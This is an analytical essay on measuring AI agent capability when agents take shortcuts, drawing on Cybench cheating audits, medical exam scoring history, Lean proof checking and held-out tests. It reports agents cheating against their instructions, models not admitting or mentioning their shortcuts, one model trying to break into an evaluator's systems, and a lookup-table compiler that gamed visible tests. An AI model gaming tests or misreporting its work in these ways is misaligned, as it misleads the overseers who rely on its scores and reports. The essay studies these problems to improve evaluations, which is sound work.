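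These bounds also depend on the audit. If it missed any shortcuts among the 132 clean passes, the lowest possible score would be below 26.1%. The audit could instead be too strict. It counted a search for a published solution as cheating even if the search found nothing, so some of the 78 passes it flagged may have had no help from a shortcut.

### Telling agents not to cheat

The other two sets of instructions help narrow the range. The standard version told agents to solve the puzzle legitimately, without reading the flag from the surrounding files or searching the internet for it. The severe version listed prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure, even for a correct flag.

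| Instructions | Runs with a shortcut attempt | Passes with a shortcut attempt | Solve rate | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 78 of 210 | 26.1% | 59.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 30 of 204 | 36.0% | 54.7% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 11 of 185 | 34.4% | 42.9% |

The standard figures leave out Grok 4.20, which mostly ended its runs without attempting the task. The highest possible scores come from the same calculation as before.

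The solve rate rose when the agents were told not to cheat, so counting shortcuts as failures had probably underestimated what they could do. Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest case. Without these instructions, it passed 19 tasks, but only eight of them cleanly. It passed 20 with the standard instructions and 14 with the severe ones, all cleanly. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that a model's result can vary by about four tasks between runs, and both increases in clean passes were larger than that.

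No single rule for counting shortcut runs works for every task. Without instructions, agents passed "diffecient" and "frog-waf" a total of 20 times, and every pass included a shortcut attempt. With the severe instructions, nine of their 11 passes on these tasks were clean, so at least some models could solve them without a shortcut. Agents without instructions also passed "failproof" and "robust-cbc" only with shortcuts. But no model passed either task cleanly under any instructions, so counting those passes as failures was probably right.

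Agents can still take a shortcut that their instructions forbid, and eight models passed at least one task with a shortcut attempt under the severe version. Runs with prohibited web searches fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which agents looked for the answer in their own environment rose from 15 to 20. Qwen 3.6 Plus wrote that it should not read a published solution, then fetched one about 80 messages later. Opus 4.8 passed fewer tasks with the severe instructions than with the standard ones, possibly because harsh warnings also discourage legitimate work, though one such difference among 21 models could be chance. Repeating the runs with the web solutions blocked would give better evidence of what the models could do without them.

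### Three cheating rates for one benchmark

Kouremetis and colleagues report that 37.1% of passes involved cheating when the agents had no instructions against it. Two earlier studies of Cybench found much lower rates. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reported in 2025 that CAISI found cheating in 0.3% of logs. The Meerkat study, which Kouremetis and colleagues cite, found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs in April 2026.

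| Study | Numerator | Denominator | Models with such passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 0.3% | Four passes that relied on solutions found online | All runs | GPT-5 and o3 |
| Meerkat, 3.4% | 16 passes by finding published solutions or overwriting tests | 464 passes | Four |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, 37.1% | 78 passes with any detected shortcut attempt | 210 passes | 20 of 22 |

The denominators explain only part of the difference. The 78 passes are 15.4% of all runs, still about 50 times CAISI's figure.

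The two studies also had only one model in common, DeepSeek-R1-0528. CAISI searched old logs, and most of its models were older and less capable than those in the later study. Neither study found that DeepSeek-R1-0528 had passed by cheating, but it passed only two tasks in the later study, so there were few passes that could have come from cheating.

The later study made internet access easier by giving agents dedicated tools for searching the web and reading pages, while CAISI found its agents going online through the command line and Python. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that instructions against cheating may also have lowered the rates in other evaluations. Such instructions can't explain CAISI's rate, because CAISI reports that its Cybench instructions did not prohibit looking up flags or solutions.

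The studies also define cheating differently. CAISI's rate includes only runs in which a shortcut produced the pass, and CAISI calls it a lower bound because its reviewers could have missed cases. In a later study, Kouremetis and colleagues required only an attempt, but they did not count guessing the flag as cheating. CAISI treated guessing as an unsuccessful form of cheating and found that every model did it on at least one task.

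Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that earlier audits greatly underestimated cheating. They may be right about current agents with good search tools, but the three rates measure different things. On a graph, cheating would appear to increase more than a hundredfold in less than a year, and much of that increase would come from changes in what the studies counted.

### Cancelled scores and retests

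Testing companies have a similar problem when they suspect that a student's score is invalid. They may cancel the score, which leaves the student with no score rather than a zero, and may offer a retest. In 1991, Brian Dalton's combined SAT score rose by 410 points between two sittings, and Educational Testing Service suspected that someone else had taken the second test. It offered him several options, including a free retest and a refund if he cancelled the score. Dalton instead submitted evidence that he had been in the room. In *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995), New York's highest court held that the company had to consider this evidence in good faith.

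Cancelling a student's score is like discarding a run, except that it usually removes the whole result. This avoids the bias that discarding can introduce. If a company removed only the suspicious answers and scored the rest, a student who had copied the hardest answers would be left with an easier test. METR refused to endorse any of its three figures, which, like cancelling a score, left no reliable result.

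Repeating every run is like having a student retake a whole test under closer supervision. The retest can be more informative for an agent than for a student, who may have studied or forgotten the material since the first test. An evaluator can rerun the same version of a model and make sure it has no record of its earlier attempts.

### What a report should state

Readers can apply a different rule if the report gives four counts for each task: clean passes, passes with a shortcut, failures with a shortcut attempt, and clean failures. These counts can be worked out from the per-task results in Kouremetis and colleagues. For example, the 22 runs on "diffecient" without instructions against cheating included no clean passes, 14 passes with a shortcut attempt, one failure with an attempt and seven clean failures. The score is 0% if shortcuts count as failures, 64% if shortcut passes count as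 successes, and 0% if all the shortcut runs are left out. The highest possible score is 68%, which counts all 15 shortcut runs as passes.

Readers could recalculate a pass rate from totals for the whole benchmark, but to recalculate a time horizon they would also need the human time for each task.

Shortcut counts mean little without a definition of a shortcut. The evaluator should report whether an unsuccessful search counts as one, what the instructions prohibited, what internet access the agents had, and how often the detection method was wrong when people checked it. If the evaluator repeated any runs, they should also give the results from before and after, and state whether the repeats included runs without a shortcut.

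Readers learn less from a general assurance. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of their knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected the results. This is a good reason to trust the scores, but readers can't tell from it how many shortcuts the reviewers caught or how they counted them.

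Publishing the trajectories lets readers apply their own definition of a shortcut as well as their own counting rule. CAISI gives the example of SWE-bench, whose public logs let outsiders assess how much the commit-history loophole had affected the leaderboard. Evaluators who can't publish everything could release the trajectories for a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest private for future tests.

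## What process scoring gives up

Scoring the process can catch shortcuts, but it can also penalise a good solution because the agent reached it in an unexpected way. Examiners in medicine ran into this problem after they began scoring doctors' decisions step by step in the 1960s.

### Patient management problems

The examiners used the patient management problem, a simulated case on paper. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2019) explain in *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning* that the candidate read a patient's first complaint and then chose actions that led towards a solution. Examiners scored every action and treated the total as a measure of clinical reasoning.

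In the early 1980s, the American Board of Internal Medicine gave patient management problems to 7,000 to 8,000 doctors a year. *Reliability, validity and efficiency of multiple choice question and patient management problem* (Norcini, Swanson and colleagues, 1985) describes the scoring. A committee put each possible action into one of six categories, and a candidate's raw score on a case was the sum of the weights of the actions they chose.

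| Category | Typical weight |
|---|---|
| Indicated and essential | +10 |
| Indicated but not essential | +5 |
| Neither indicated nor contraindicated | 0 |
| Not indicated but not harmful | −2 |
| Not indicated, and expensive or somewhat dangerous | −6 |
| Not indicated and dangerous | −12 |

Suppose a case has two essential actions. One doctor recognises the disease, takes both actions and stops, scoring 20. Another takes both, adds four actions that are indicated but not essential, and orders three harmless tests that the patient doesn't need, scoring 20 + 20 − 6 = 34. The extra 14 points may come from caution or uncertainty as easily as from better judgement.

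The weights were also hard to justify. Schuwirth, Blackmore and colleagues report in *How to write short cases for assessing problem-solving skills* that experts usually agreed on the correct solution to a case but had difficulty agreeing on the best way to reach it. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth note that experts also gave different amounts of credit to the same decisions.

Another problem was that a candidate's score on one case said little about the next. Correlations between cases were only about 0.1 to 0.2. If any two cases correlate at r, the reliability of a test with k cases is:

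kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.15, 12 cases give a reliability of 0.68 and 36 give 0.86. Longer cases allow more detail in each but leave time for fewer of them. The board's 1980 examination spent six hours on 16 patient management problems and had a reliability of 0.72. Norcini and colleagues calculated that four hours of these problems would have a reliability of 0.63, compared with 0.86 for four hours of multiple-choice questions.

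Lower reliability might have been acceptable if the problems had measured something that the questions missed, but Norcini and colleagues found correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 between the two formats over three years, after correcting for random error. Earlier studies had found correlations of only 0.2 to 0.5, which some researchers took as a sign that the formats measured different things. Random error lowers correlations, however. If two tests have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, a true correlation of 0.9 between the underlying abilities will appear as 0.9 × √(0.9 × 0.3), or about 0.47.

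They also compared both formats with ratings from the directors of the candidates' training programmes. Together the formats explained 12% to 15% of the variation in these ratings, and only 3% to 13% of that explained variation came from patient management problems alone. Six hours of process scoring had therefore added very little, although the ratings may have been a crude standard, and some of the multiple-choice questions also described patients, which would increase the overlap between the formats.

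Evaluators of agents can make the same mistake if they take disagreement between a process score and an outcome check as proof that the process score captures something the outcome check misses. The process score may just be noisier. A better test is whether it improves predictions of how the agent does on new tasks.

### Experienced doctors and checklists

Examiners also score the process in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move between stations and often interview actors playing patients. At each station, an examiner can tick off items on a checklist or give a global rating, an overall judgement of the performance.

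In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) compared 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family-practice residents and 14 experienced family physicians. Each participant conducted two 15-minute interviews, which an examiner scored with both a yes-or-no checklist and global ratings. The experienced physicians scored significantly higher than the other groups on the global ratings but significantly lower on the checklists.

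A likely reason is that an experienced doctor who suspects a particular illness asks questions to confirm it or rule it out, and skips others that the checklist rewards. But the participants' diagnoses don't settle which measure was right, because accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002) concluded that examiners needed to know how experts' interviews differ from novices' before they could design better measures.

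Checklists don't always fail in this way. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, 45 physicians performed ultrasound scans of the heart, and both a checklist and a global rating distinguished levels of expertise. The checklist had five-point items instead of yes-or-no ones. The task may also have suited a checklist better, because a scan of a healthy heart under standard conditions leaves less room for different approaches than an interview does.

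*Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* warns that global ratings are open to subjectivity and bias. They did somewhat better than a checklist in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*. Among 142 candidates, knowledge test scores had a correlation of 0.27 with the global rating and a statistically insignificant 0.14 with the checklist. Neither correlation is strong, and practical skill involves more than written knowledge.

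### Scoring only the decisions that matter

Canada's national licensing examination replaced patient management problems with key-feature cases in 1992. The Medical Council of Canada's *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012) defines a key feature as a critical step in resolving a problem, a step where candidates are likely to make mistakes, or an especially difficult part of managing the problem. Candidates get credit only for these steps, not for general thoroughness.

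One example concerns a woman who is 31 weeks pregnant and has painless vaginal bleeding. The case has four key features, worth a point each:

- consider placenta previa, in which the placenta lies too low in the womb;
- avoid a pelvic examination, which could cause fatal bleeding;
- avoid sending the patient home;
- order a pelvic ultrasound.

The candidate names a diagnosis and then selects from 16 possible actions. Anyone who selects more than six gets zero for the last three features. A candidate with the right diagnosis and six suitable actions scores 100%, but adding a harmless seventh, such as a syphilis test, lowers the score to 25%. This rule stops candidates from collecting points by choosing everything, but it severely penalizes one unnecessary test.

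The example also contains an error that can occur in any scoring key. The key penalises option 9, labelled as a fetal scalp monitor, but on the candidate's list option 9 is a blood-clotting test and the monitor is option 7. A program that marked by number would deduct a point from candidates who ordered the clotting test and would not penalise those who ordered the monitor.

Key-feature cases are short, so examiners can fit 30 to 40 into half a day, compared with 10 to 12 patient management problems. In 11 examinations analysed in *Electronic assessment of clinical reasoning* (2017), key-feature cases were more reliable than single-best-answer questions about cases and agreed more closely with students' OSCE scores.

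The same idea can improve checklists. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) compared 155 medical students' scores on full and shortened checklists for six simulated patients. The full lists had about 20 items each, and the shortened ones kept the items that four clinicians picked as helping to distinguish between competing diagnoses.

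| Measure | Full checklist | Shortened checklist |
|---|---|---|
| How well items separated stronger and weaker students | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy of the actors' recording (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Generalisability of scores | 0.504 | 0.533 |

Internal consistency was higher even though shorter tests are usually less reliable, but generalisability improved only slightly. Yudkowsky and colleagues concluded that the removed items had added construct-irrelevant variance, because students could perform them without thinking.

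Key-feature scoring partly moves away from process scoring. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth point out that it mainly captures the decisions that clinical reasoning produces, and that a good way to assess the reasoning itself had still not been found. They suggest that decisions are easier to test because a case usually has only one or a few defensible decisions, but there may be many good ways to reason about it.

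### A rubric that fails the better solution

A process rubric is based on a theory of how to do the task. If the theory covers only one sound method, agents that use another will find it harder to score well, for reasons unrelated to the capability being tested.

Suppose an evaluator watches the diagnosing agent repair the leap-year bug and turns its steps into a rubric, with each step worth a quarter of a point. Another agent given the task reads the error message, opens the date-handling code and sees that the leap-year rule is wrong. It searches the project and finds two more copies of the rule in places where no user has reported a crash. It deletes all three and uses the programming language's standard date library instead. It then writes a short script to check the new code on all 146,097 days of the calendar's 400-year cycle.

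| Requirement | Diagnosing agent | Library agent | Copying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the program with 29 February | Yes | No | No |
| Rewrites the leap-year rule | Yes | No, deletes it | Yes |
| Runs the program with three other dates | Yes | No, uses a script | No |
| Passes the hidden tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | **1.0** | **0.25** | **0.5** |

The library agent's patch is the best of the three because it also prevents two unreported crashes. The agent's trajectory contains clear evidence that it diagnosed the problem. Yet the library agent received half the score of the copying agent, whose fix happens to change the expected rule.

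A key-feature version would require an agent to find the faulty code without opening a later fix, and to pass the hidden tests. The diagnosing agent and the library agent meet both requirements, and the copying agent meets only the second. This version still contains a theory of the task, but one that most programmers would accept. It would be harder to write such a short list for open-ended work like designing an experiment.

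The cost of a narrow rubric can be put in numbers. Let q be the share of a capable agent's successful runs that use the expected method, and u the probability that the rubric accepts a successful run with a different sound method. If the rubric always accepts the expected method, the agent passes with probability:

(1 − s)(q + (1 − q)u)

where s is the miss rate of the outcome check alone. Take two equally capable agents with s = 0.1, and a rubric with u = 0.4. An agent that uses the expected method in 90% of its successful runs passes about 85% of the time, while one that uses it in 50% passes 63% of the time. The 22-point gap comes entirely from their choice of method. If the evaluator broadens the rubric so that u = 0.9, the gap shrinks to less than four points.

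Evaluators can raise u by reading runs that passed the outcome check but failed the rubric, since these runs will include unexpected but sound methods. Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a very general question and reading example transcripts before narrowing the question to specific conditions. They applied a similar test to the benchmark itself, using a rubric for faulty airline tasks to check whether an instruction allowed several reasonable readings while the answer key accepted only one. Outcome checks can therefore also encode a theory of the task, but usually only of its result.

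### What the record leaves out

A process score can also be wrong when the trajectory doesn't show what the agent was doing. All five models that AISI tested had attempted shortcuts, and in July 2026 it examined how well the models' own words revealed them. AISI counted any action that was outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule as cheating, even if the model didn't mean to deceive anyone.

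The models were unreliable when asked whether they had cheated. They did not consistently acknowledge their attempts, and they called their conduct wrong less than half the time. Some described what they had done but said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. It may therefore help to ask a model which files and websites it used, rather than whether it cheated, and check its answer against the record.

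The models also often took a shortcut without mentioning it in their visible reasoning. This finding excludes GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, because the institute did not have full access to their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 could decide how much to write before each action and rarely wrote anything before taking a shortcut, so a missing explanation doesn't imply that it was hiding something. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. The institute also cited its earlier research, where it argued that people may become less able to oversee models over time.

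The best reply is to score what agents do instead of the reasons they give. *Scoring Computerized Patient Simulations* describes a medical examination, field-tested by the US National Board of Medical Examiners in 1989 and 1990, that scored candidates' actions and not their explanations. Candidates typed in the actions they wanted to take, and a computer matched these against 3,000 recognised actions. The scoring key listed actions that were essential to take or avoid, with partial credit for timing, order and appropriateness.

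Actions can leave evidence even if the agent never mentions them. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt failed, but it set off a security alert, so the institute did not need the model's account to know about it.

An agent's actions don't always show why it opened a file or whether it remembered a published fix. Visible reasoning, when available, can help clarify both. A written plan to copy a fix is strong evidence of a shortcut, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the agent worked out the answer itself.

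### Mistakes by model judges

If language models review the trajectories, their mistakes affect the score. Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that this only replaces one evaluation problem with another, because the reviewer must also be evaluated. They reply that looking for one specified behaviour in a finished record is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is an unreliable agent can still be a competent reviewer.

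Their review of τ-bench Airline provides some support for this. The table compares their verdicts on the 50 tasks with those of two models and the team at Amazon. The last column shows agreement adjusted for chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Compared with the researchers' verdicts | Same verdict | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 41 of 50 | 0.64 |
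| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 of 50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 36 of 50 | 0.44 |

Claude agreed with the researchers nearly as often as the Amazon team did. However, the researchers had seen an initial set of automated labels before checking the tasks by hand, which may have brought their verdicts closer to the models'.

Even an accurate judge can make a score worse if shortcuts are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 passes used a shortcut, and a judge detects 90% of shortcuts but flags 5% of honest passes. It will flag 18 shortcut passes and 49 honest ones. Cancelling all 67 would remove more than twice as many honest passes as there were shortcuts. If 300 of the passes had used a shortcut, the judge would flag 270 of them and only 35 honest passes.

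An evaluator can correct the overall rate without knowing which flags are right. If d is the judge's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate, then:

share of passes with a shortcut = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

In the first case, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05), or 2%, which is correct. But the estimate is sensitive to errors in f. If the evaluator thought f was 6% instead of 5%, the same 67 flags would imply a shortcut rate of only 0.8%. Evaluators therefore need to check a large sample of honest runs to estimate f well, and they still have to read the flagged runs before cancelling any particular pass.

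### The cost of reading trajectories

Long trajectories are expensive to review because a strong model may have to read a million tokens several times while the evaluator refines the rubric. On a fixed budget, that leaves less money for additional tasks or runs.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that reviewing a run costs less than producing one. An agent typically rereads its record so far at each step, while a judge can read the full record once. If a run has 200 steps and each adds 5,000 tokens, the final record is one million tokens long, but the agent has processed about 100 million. Three judges reading the whole record would process three million in total. The saving is smaller if the agent's software stores earlier computations or shortens the record.

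Human review is harder to scale. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Most reviewers will read selected passages instead, and may miss a shortcut elsewhere. AISI says that checking for cheating slows down its evaluations, and that fast release schedules may leave outside evaluators too little time to do it properly.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than doing additional runs. That is plausible when nobody yet knows how agents are passing the tasks. Once reviewers have read a good sample of logs and found few problems, more tasks may be the better use of the money, as the short medical cases were.

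### Training on a process score

Medical students who know that a checklist rewards thoroughness can learn to ask every question on it without thinking about the patient. A model trained on a process score may similarly learn to produce trajectories that satisfy the grader, so developers should not train on any process score they want to use as evidence of the intended capability.

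## Where outcome checks are enough

Scoring an agent's process costs money and can penalize good work, so evaluators have reason to avoid it when checking the end result is enough. Some people argue that only the end result should ever count.

### The argument that only results matter

Kirgis and colleagues call this the "a win is a win" principle. Written out as premises, the argument is roughly:

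1. People use agents to get results.
2. An outcome check records whether an agent got the result.
3. An agent that succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has shown ability by finding it, and evaluators shouldn't dictate how agents work.
4. Separate tests can cover other concerns, such as costly actions or failure to recover from mistakes.
5. A benchmark should therefore score results and ignore the method.

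Hardly anyone uses the results an agent produces on a benchmark, even though people mostly use agents to get results. The project's programmers fixed the leap-year bug before it became a test task, so the agent's patch is useful only as evidence of what the agent would do with other bugs. Kirgis and colleagues similarly reply that the argument conflates evaluation with deployment, because a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave in practice. An evaluator therefore has to ask whether a success would still occur after a small change in the scaffold, the environment or the model.

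The premise about unforeseen shortcuts is partly right. Decoding BrowseComp's answer key took skill, but not the browsing skill that people assume the score measures. Separate tests don't solve this problem either, because a test for harmful actions can detect them but can't correct a capability score that shortcuts have inflated.

Kirgis and colleagues also say that evaluators must analyse trajectories to find out whether a success would survive such a change. This seems too strong, because an evaluator can change the scaffold or the environment, run the agent again and look only at the results. If the agent passes as often as before, its success survived that change, whatever method it used.

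An outcome check can be enough when the claim is about the result itself, when an undeserved pass is very unlikely, when the shortcut will be just as available and acceptable in real use, or when the claim is that the agent lacks the capability.

### Claims about the result itself

If the claim is only that a result is correct, the method doesn't matter. Mathematical proof is a clear example. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. A program called Lean does this checking. A proof that passes establishes its theorem, even if its author found it by luck.

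One 2026 example concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges in the shortest route between its two most distant corners. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that the diameter never exceeds the number of faces minus the dimension (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). A cube has a diameter of 3, which equals its limit of 6 − 3.

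Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, recounts that Francisco Santos disproved the Hirsch conjecture in 2010 with a shape whose diameter was 5% over the conjectured limit. That left open a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says the diameter is at most some polynomial in the number of faces and the dimension. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running a collaborative project in 2010 to prove or disprove this weaker claim. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of it by an internal model.

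Huiberts, who works on optimisation, had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. The certificate is an outcome check with no process evidence, and it is a good reason to believe the theorem.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches what the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, in which a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> never equals c<sup>n</sup> for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so the statement is false.

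A mistake that makes a formal statement impossible to prove would soon be noticed, so one that makes it too easy is more dangerous. If a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem covered only n = 4, Lean would accept a proof of that case, which Fermat himself settled.

In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its theorems, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

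Even reading the statement can take a lot of work. The formal statement of one famous theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports never having met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the difficult definitions.

A proof also establishes only what its theorem states. The conjecture matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems. In theory, the method moves from corner to corner of a polytope. The disproof rules out a version that always finishes in polynomial time while visiting only exact corners. But Huiberts expects little practical effect, because real programs use many tricks that this description leaves out. Huiberts also quotes an AI's estimate that the dimension of the smallest polytope in the construction is a number with about ten quintillion digits.

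An unsolved problem has an advantage as a test of capability because there is no published answer to copy. Before the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was disproved, researchers disagreed about whether it was true, and Huiberts writes that most would not have bet either way, so the model could not have looked the answer up.

The model could still have had help. Faisal notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do or how much its researchers steered the work. The theorem holds either way, but any help would affect how much credit the model deserves.

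Earlier human work matters too. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved part of a result in quantum information and left a stronger version open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he says that OpenAI's proof of the stronger version starts where his 2016 paper left off, then goes beyond the limits of that paper's strategy.

Some developers have described in more detail how people and models divided the work. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's account of ten earlier results. According to that account, the model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. When Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic reported that people wrote only the one-line goal and occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. But the theorem already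 had a published proof, so the run is much stronger evidence that the agents can formalise mathematics than that they can discover it.

### When an undeserved pass is very unlikely

Outcomes alone can support a capability claim if the false-pass rate is low enough. If an agent has a 50% chance of being capable before the test, a false-pass rate of 1% makes it about 99% likely to be capable after it passes. Fresh tasks, an isolated grader and held-out tests all lower the false-pass rate, but each protects against different shortcuts.

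**Fresh tasks** leave the agent no answer to find or remember. Ganhotra (2026) describes how public tasks stop being fresh in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI warned in its GPT-5.5 launch material that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Better models probably account for much of the rise, but the scores don't show how much. A successor, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), is meant to be cleaner and harder to game. LiveCodeBench instead dates its coding problems, so an evaluator can use only those that appeared after a model's training data ended.

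**An isolated grader** keeps the agent from changing the grading or getting invalid work accepted. One of DeepMind's agents, for example, got unproven statements accepted as proofs. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package registry, guards against some of this. The evaluator writes the theorem in one file, and the agent supplies its proof in another. Comparator checks that the agent has proved the evaluator's theorem using only permitted axioms. Without that restriction, an agent could add the theorem as an axiom. Comparator can also run a second proof checker, which helps because Lean's own has had at least one bug that threatened its soundness.

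**Held-out tests** are tests that the agent never sees. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used them on 30 tasks in which agents build complete programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agent receives a specification and a set of visible tests, each of which covers one feature. The held-out tests combine the same features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. The gap is:

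Δ = s<sub>visible</sub> − s<sub>held-out</sub>

where each s is the share of tests that the program passes. Almost every agent did nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but results on the held-out tests varied widely. Large gaps were more common on larger programs. The gap that only one run in ten exceeded grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

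Three of the programs illustrate what the gap can mean.

| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Genuine C compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Database with features built separately | 100% | 35% | 65 points |

To make the first compiler, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The software that managed the run selected programs by their score on the visible tests, so it chose this version over the genuine compiler. If it had used the held-out tests, it would have chosen the genuine one.

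Zhao and colleagues' evidence does not show that every positive Δ means the agent gamed the tests, although they treat it that way and call Δ the "reward hacking gap". Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. More often, the agent had built each feature separately and the features didn't work together, as in the database. The held-out tests may also be harder. When agents could see some tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to nine on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. It barely changed on several other tasks, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the combinations themselves were difficult.

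An evaluator who uses the held-out score doesn't have to decide whether the agent gamed the visible tests or did its best. A database that can't handle combined queries fails the held-out tests that use them either way.

However, held-out tests don't catch every shortcut. The copied leap-year fix, for example, would pass them all. A small gap also doesn't prove that a program is correct, since even the held-out tests cover only some cases.

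Evaluators usually need some process evidence to show that the false-pass rate is low, such as a search for exploits and a review of a sample of passing trajectories. If neither finds a problem, they can score the remaining runs by outcome and repeat the checks when the tasks change or when they test a stronger model.

### When the shortcut will also work in use

A shortcut doesn't distort a forecast of real performance if the agent can use it as often in real work as in the test, and if users would accept it. Submitting a published sorting network to an engineer who needs one meets both conditions. Copying a bug's later fix doesn't meet the first, because a new bug has no fix to copy. Reading one customer's private records to answer another customer's question doesn't meet the second, because users wouldn't accept it even if the agent could do it every day.

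A shortcut can also be available more often in one setting than in another. Suppose an agent can solve 40% of tasks unaided and passes any other task if it finds a ready answer online. If half of the other tasks in a benchmark have such answers, the agent scores 40% + 30% = 70%. If only a tenth of them do in a company's own work, it will succeed on 40% + 6% = 46%. Looking up answers is acceptable in both places, but the benchmark overstates the agent's success rate at the company by 24 points.

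A company could avoid this error by testing the agent on a random sample of its own past support requests, with the same tools and access the agent will have when deployed. The test files must leave out the replies that staff sent, or the agent could copy them. The company could then use the pass rate as a forecast without checking how the agent found each answer. But the forecast would hold only while conditions stayed similar. If the agent relied on one website and that site closed, the company would have to test the agent again.

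### Claims that an agent lacks a capability

False passes can only raise a score, so they can't lead an evaluator to conclude wrongly that an agent is incapable. If an agent fails 200 independent attempts at a kind of task, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate under the same conditions is below about 1.5%. Such failures are even stronger evidence of an agent's limits if it had accidental help. This would apply to GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the UK's simulated company network if it had the same unintended access as the newer models.

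Faulty tests can also cause failures, though. Ganhotra reports that OpenAI audited the public part of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026 and found about 30% of its tasks broken. OpenAI had recommended that benchmark only five months earlier, when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct patches over unstated details, such as a helper function's name, and others checked for behaviour that the task never mentioned. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks rejected every correct answer, an agent that could solve 80% of them would score only 56%.

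Tests may wrongly reject valid patches less often in some projects. METR had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one of the issues. But METR did not choose the patches at random, and they came from only a few projects.

Weak effort can also cause failures. For example, a grader may count a refusal as a failure even though the model never tried the task. Kirgis and colleagues also cite evaluations in which tool-use errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks, and cybersecurity tests in which agents kept improving as their token budgets grew by orders of magnitude.

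An evaluator who concludes that an agent can't do a task needs to show that the task was sound and that the agent had a fair chance. That could mean trying several scaffolds, allowing a larger budget and reading the failed runs. The evaluator doesn't need to search the passes for shortcuts, but needs to examine the failures more closely than usual.

### What a valid outcome check still misses

Even when an outcome check supports the claim an evaluator wants to make, it may miss other things that matter in use.

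Outcome checks can miss harm done along the way. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a project's code. Both score zero, even though the second destroyed somebody's work. An agent can also pass despite doing harm if the check covers only the files that the agent was supposed to change.

Quality is another consideration. In METR's study, by Parker Whitfill and three colleagues, four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of those. METR used this figure to adjust for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency. For example, if they accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 34/68, or 50%.

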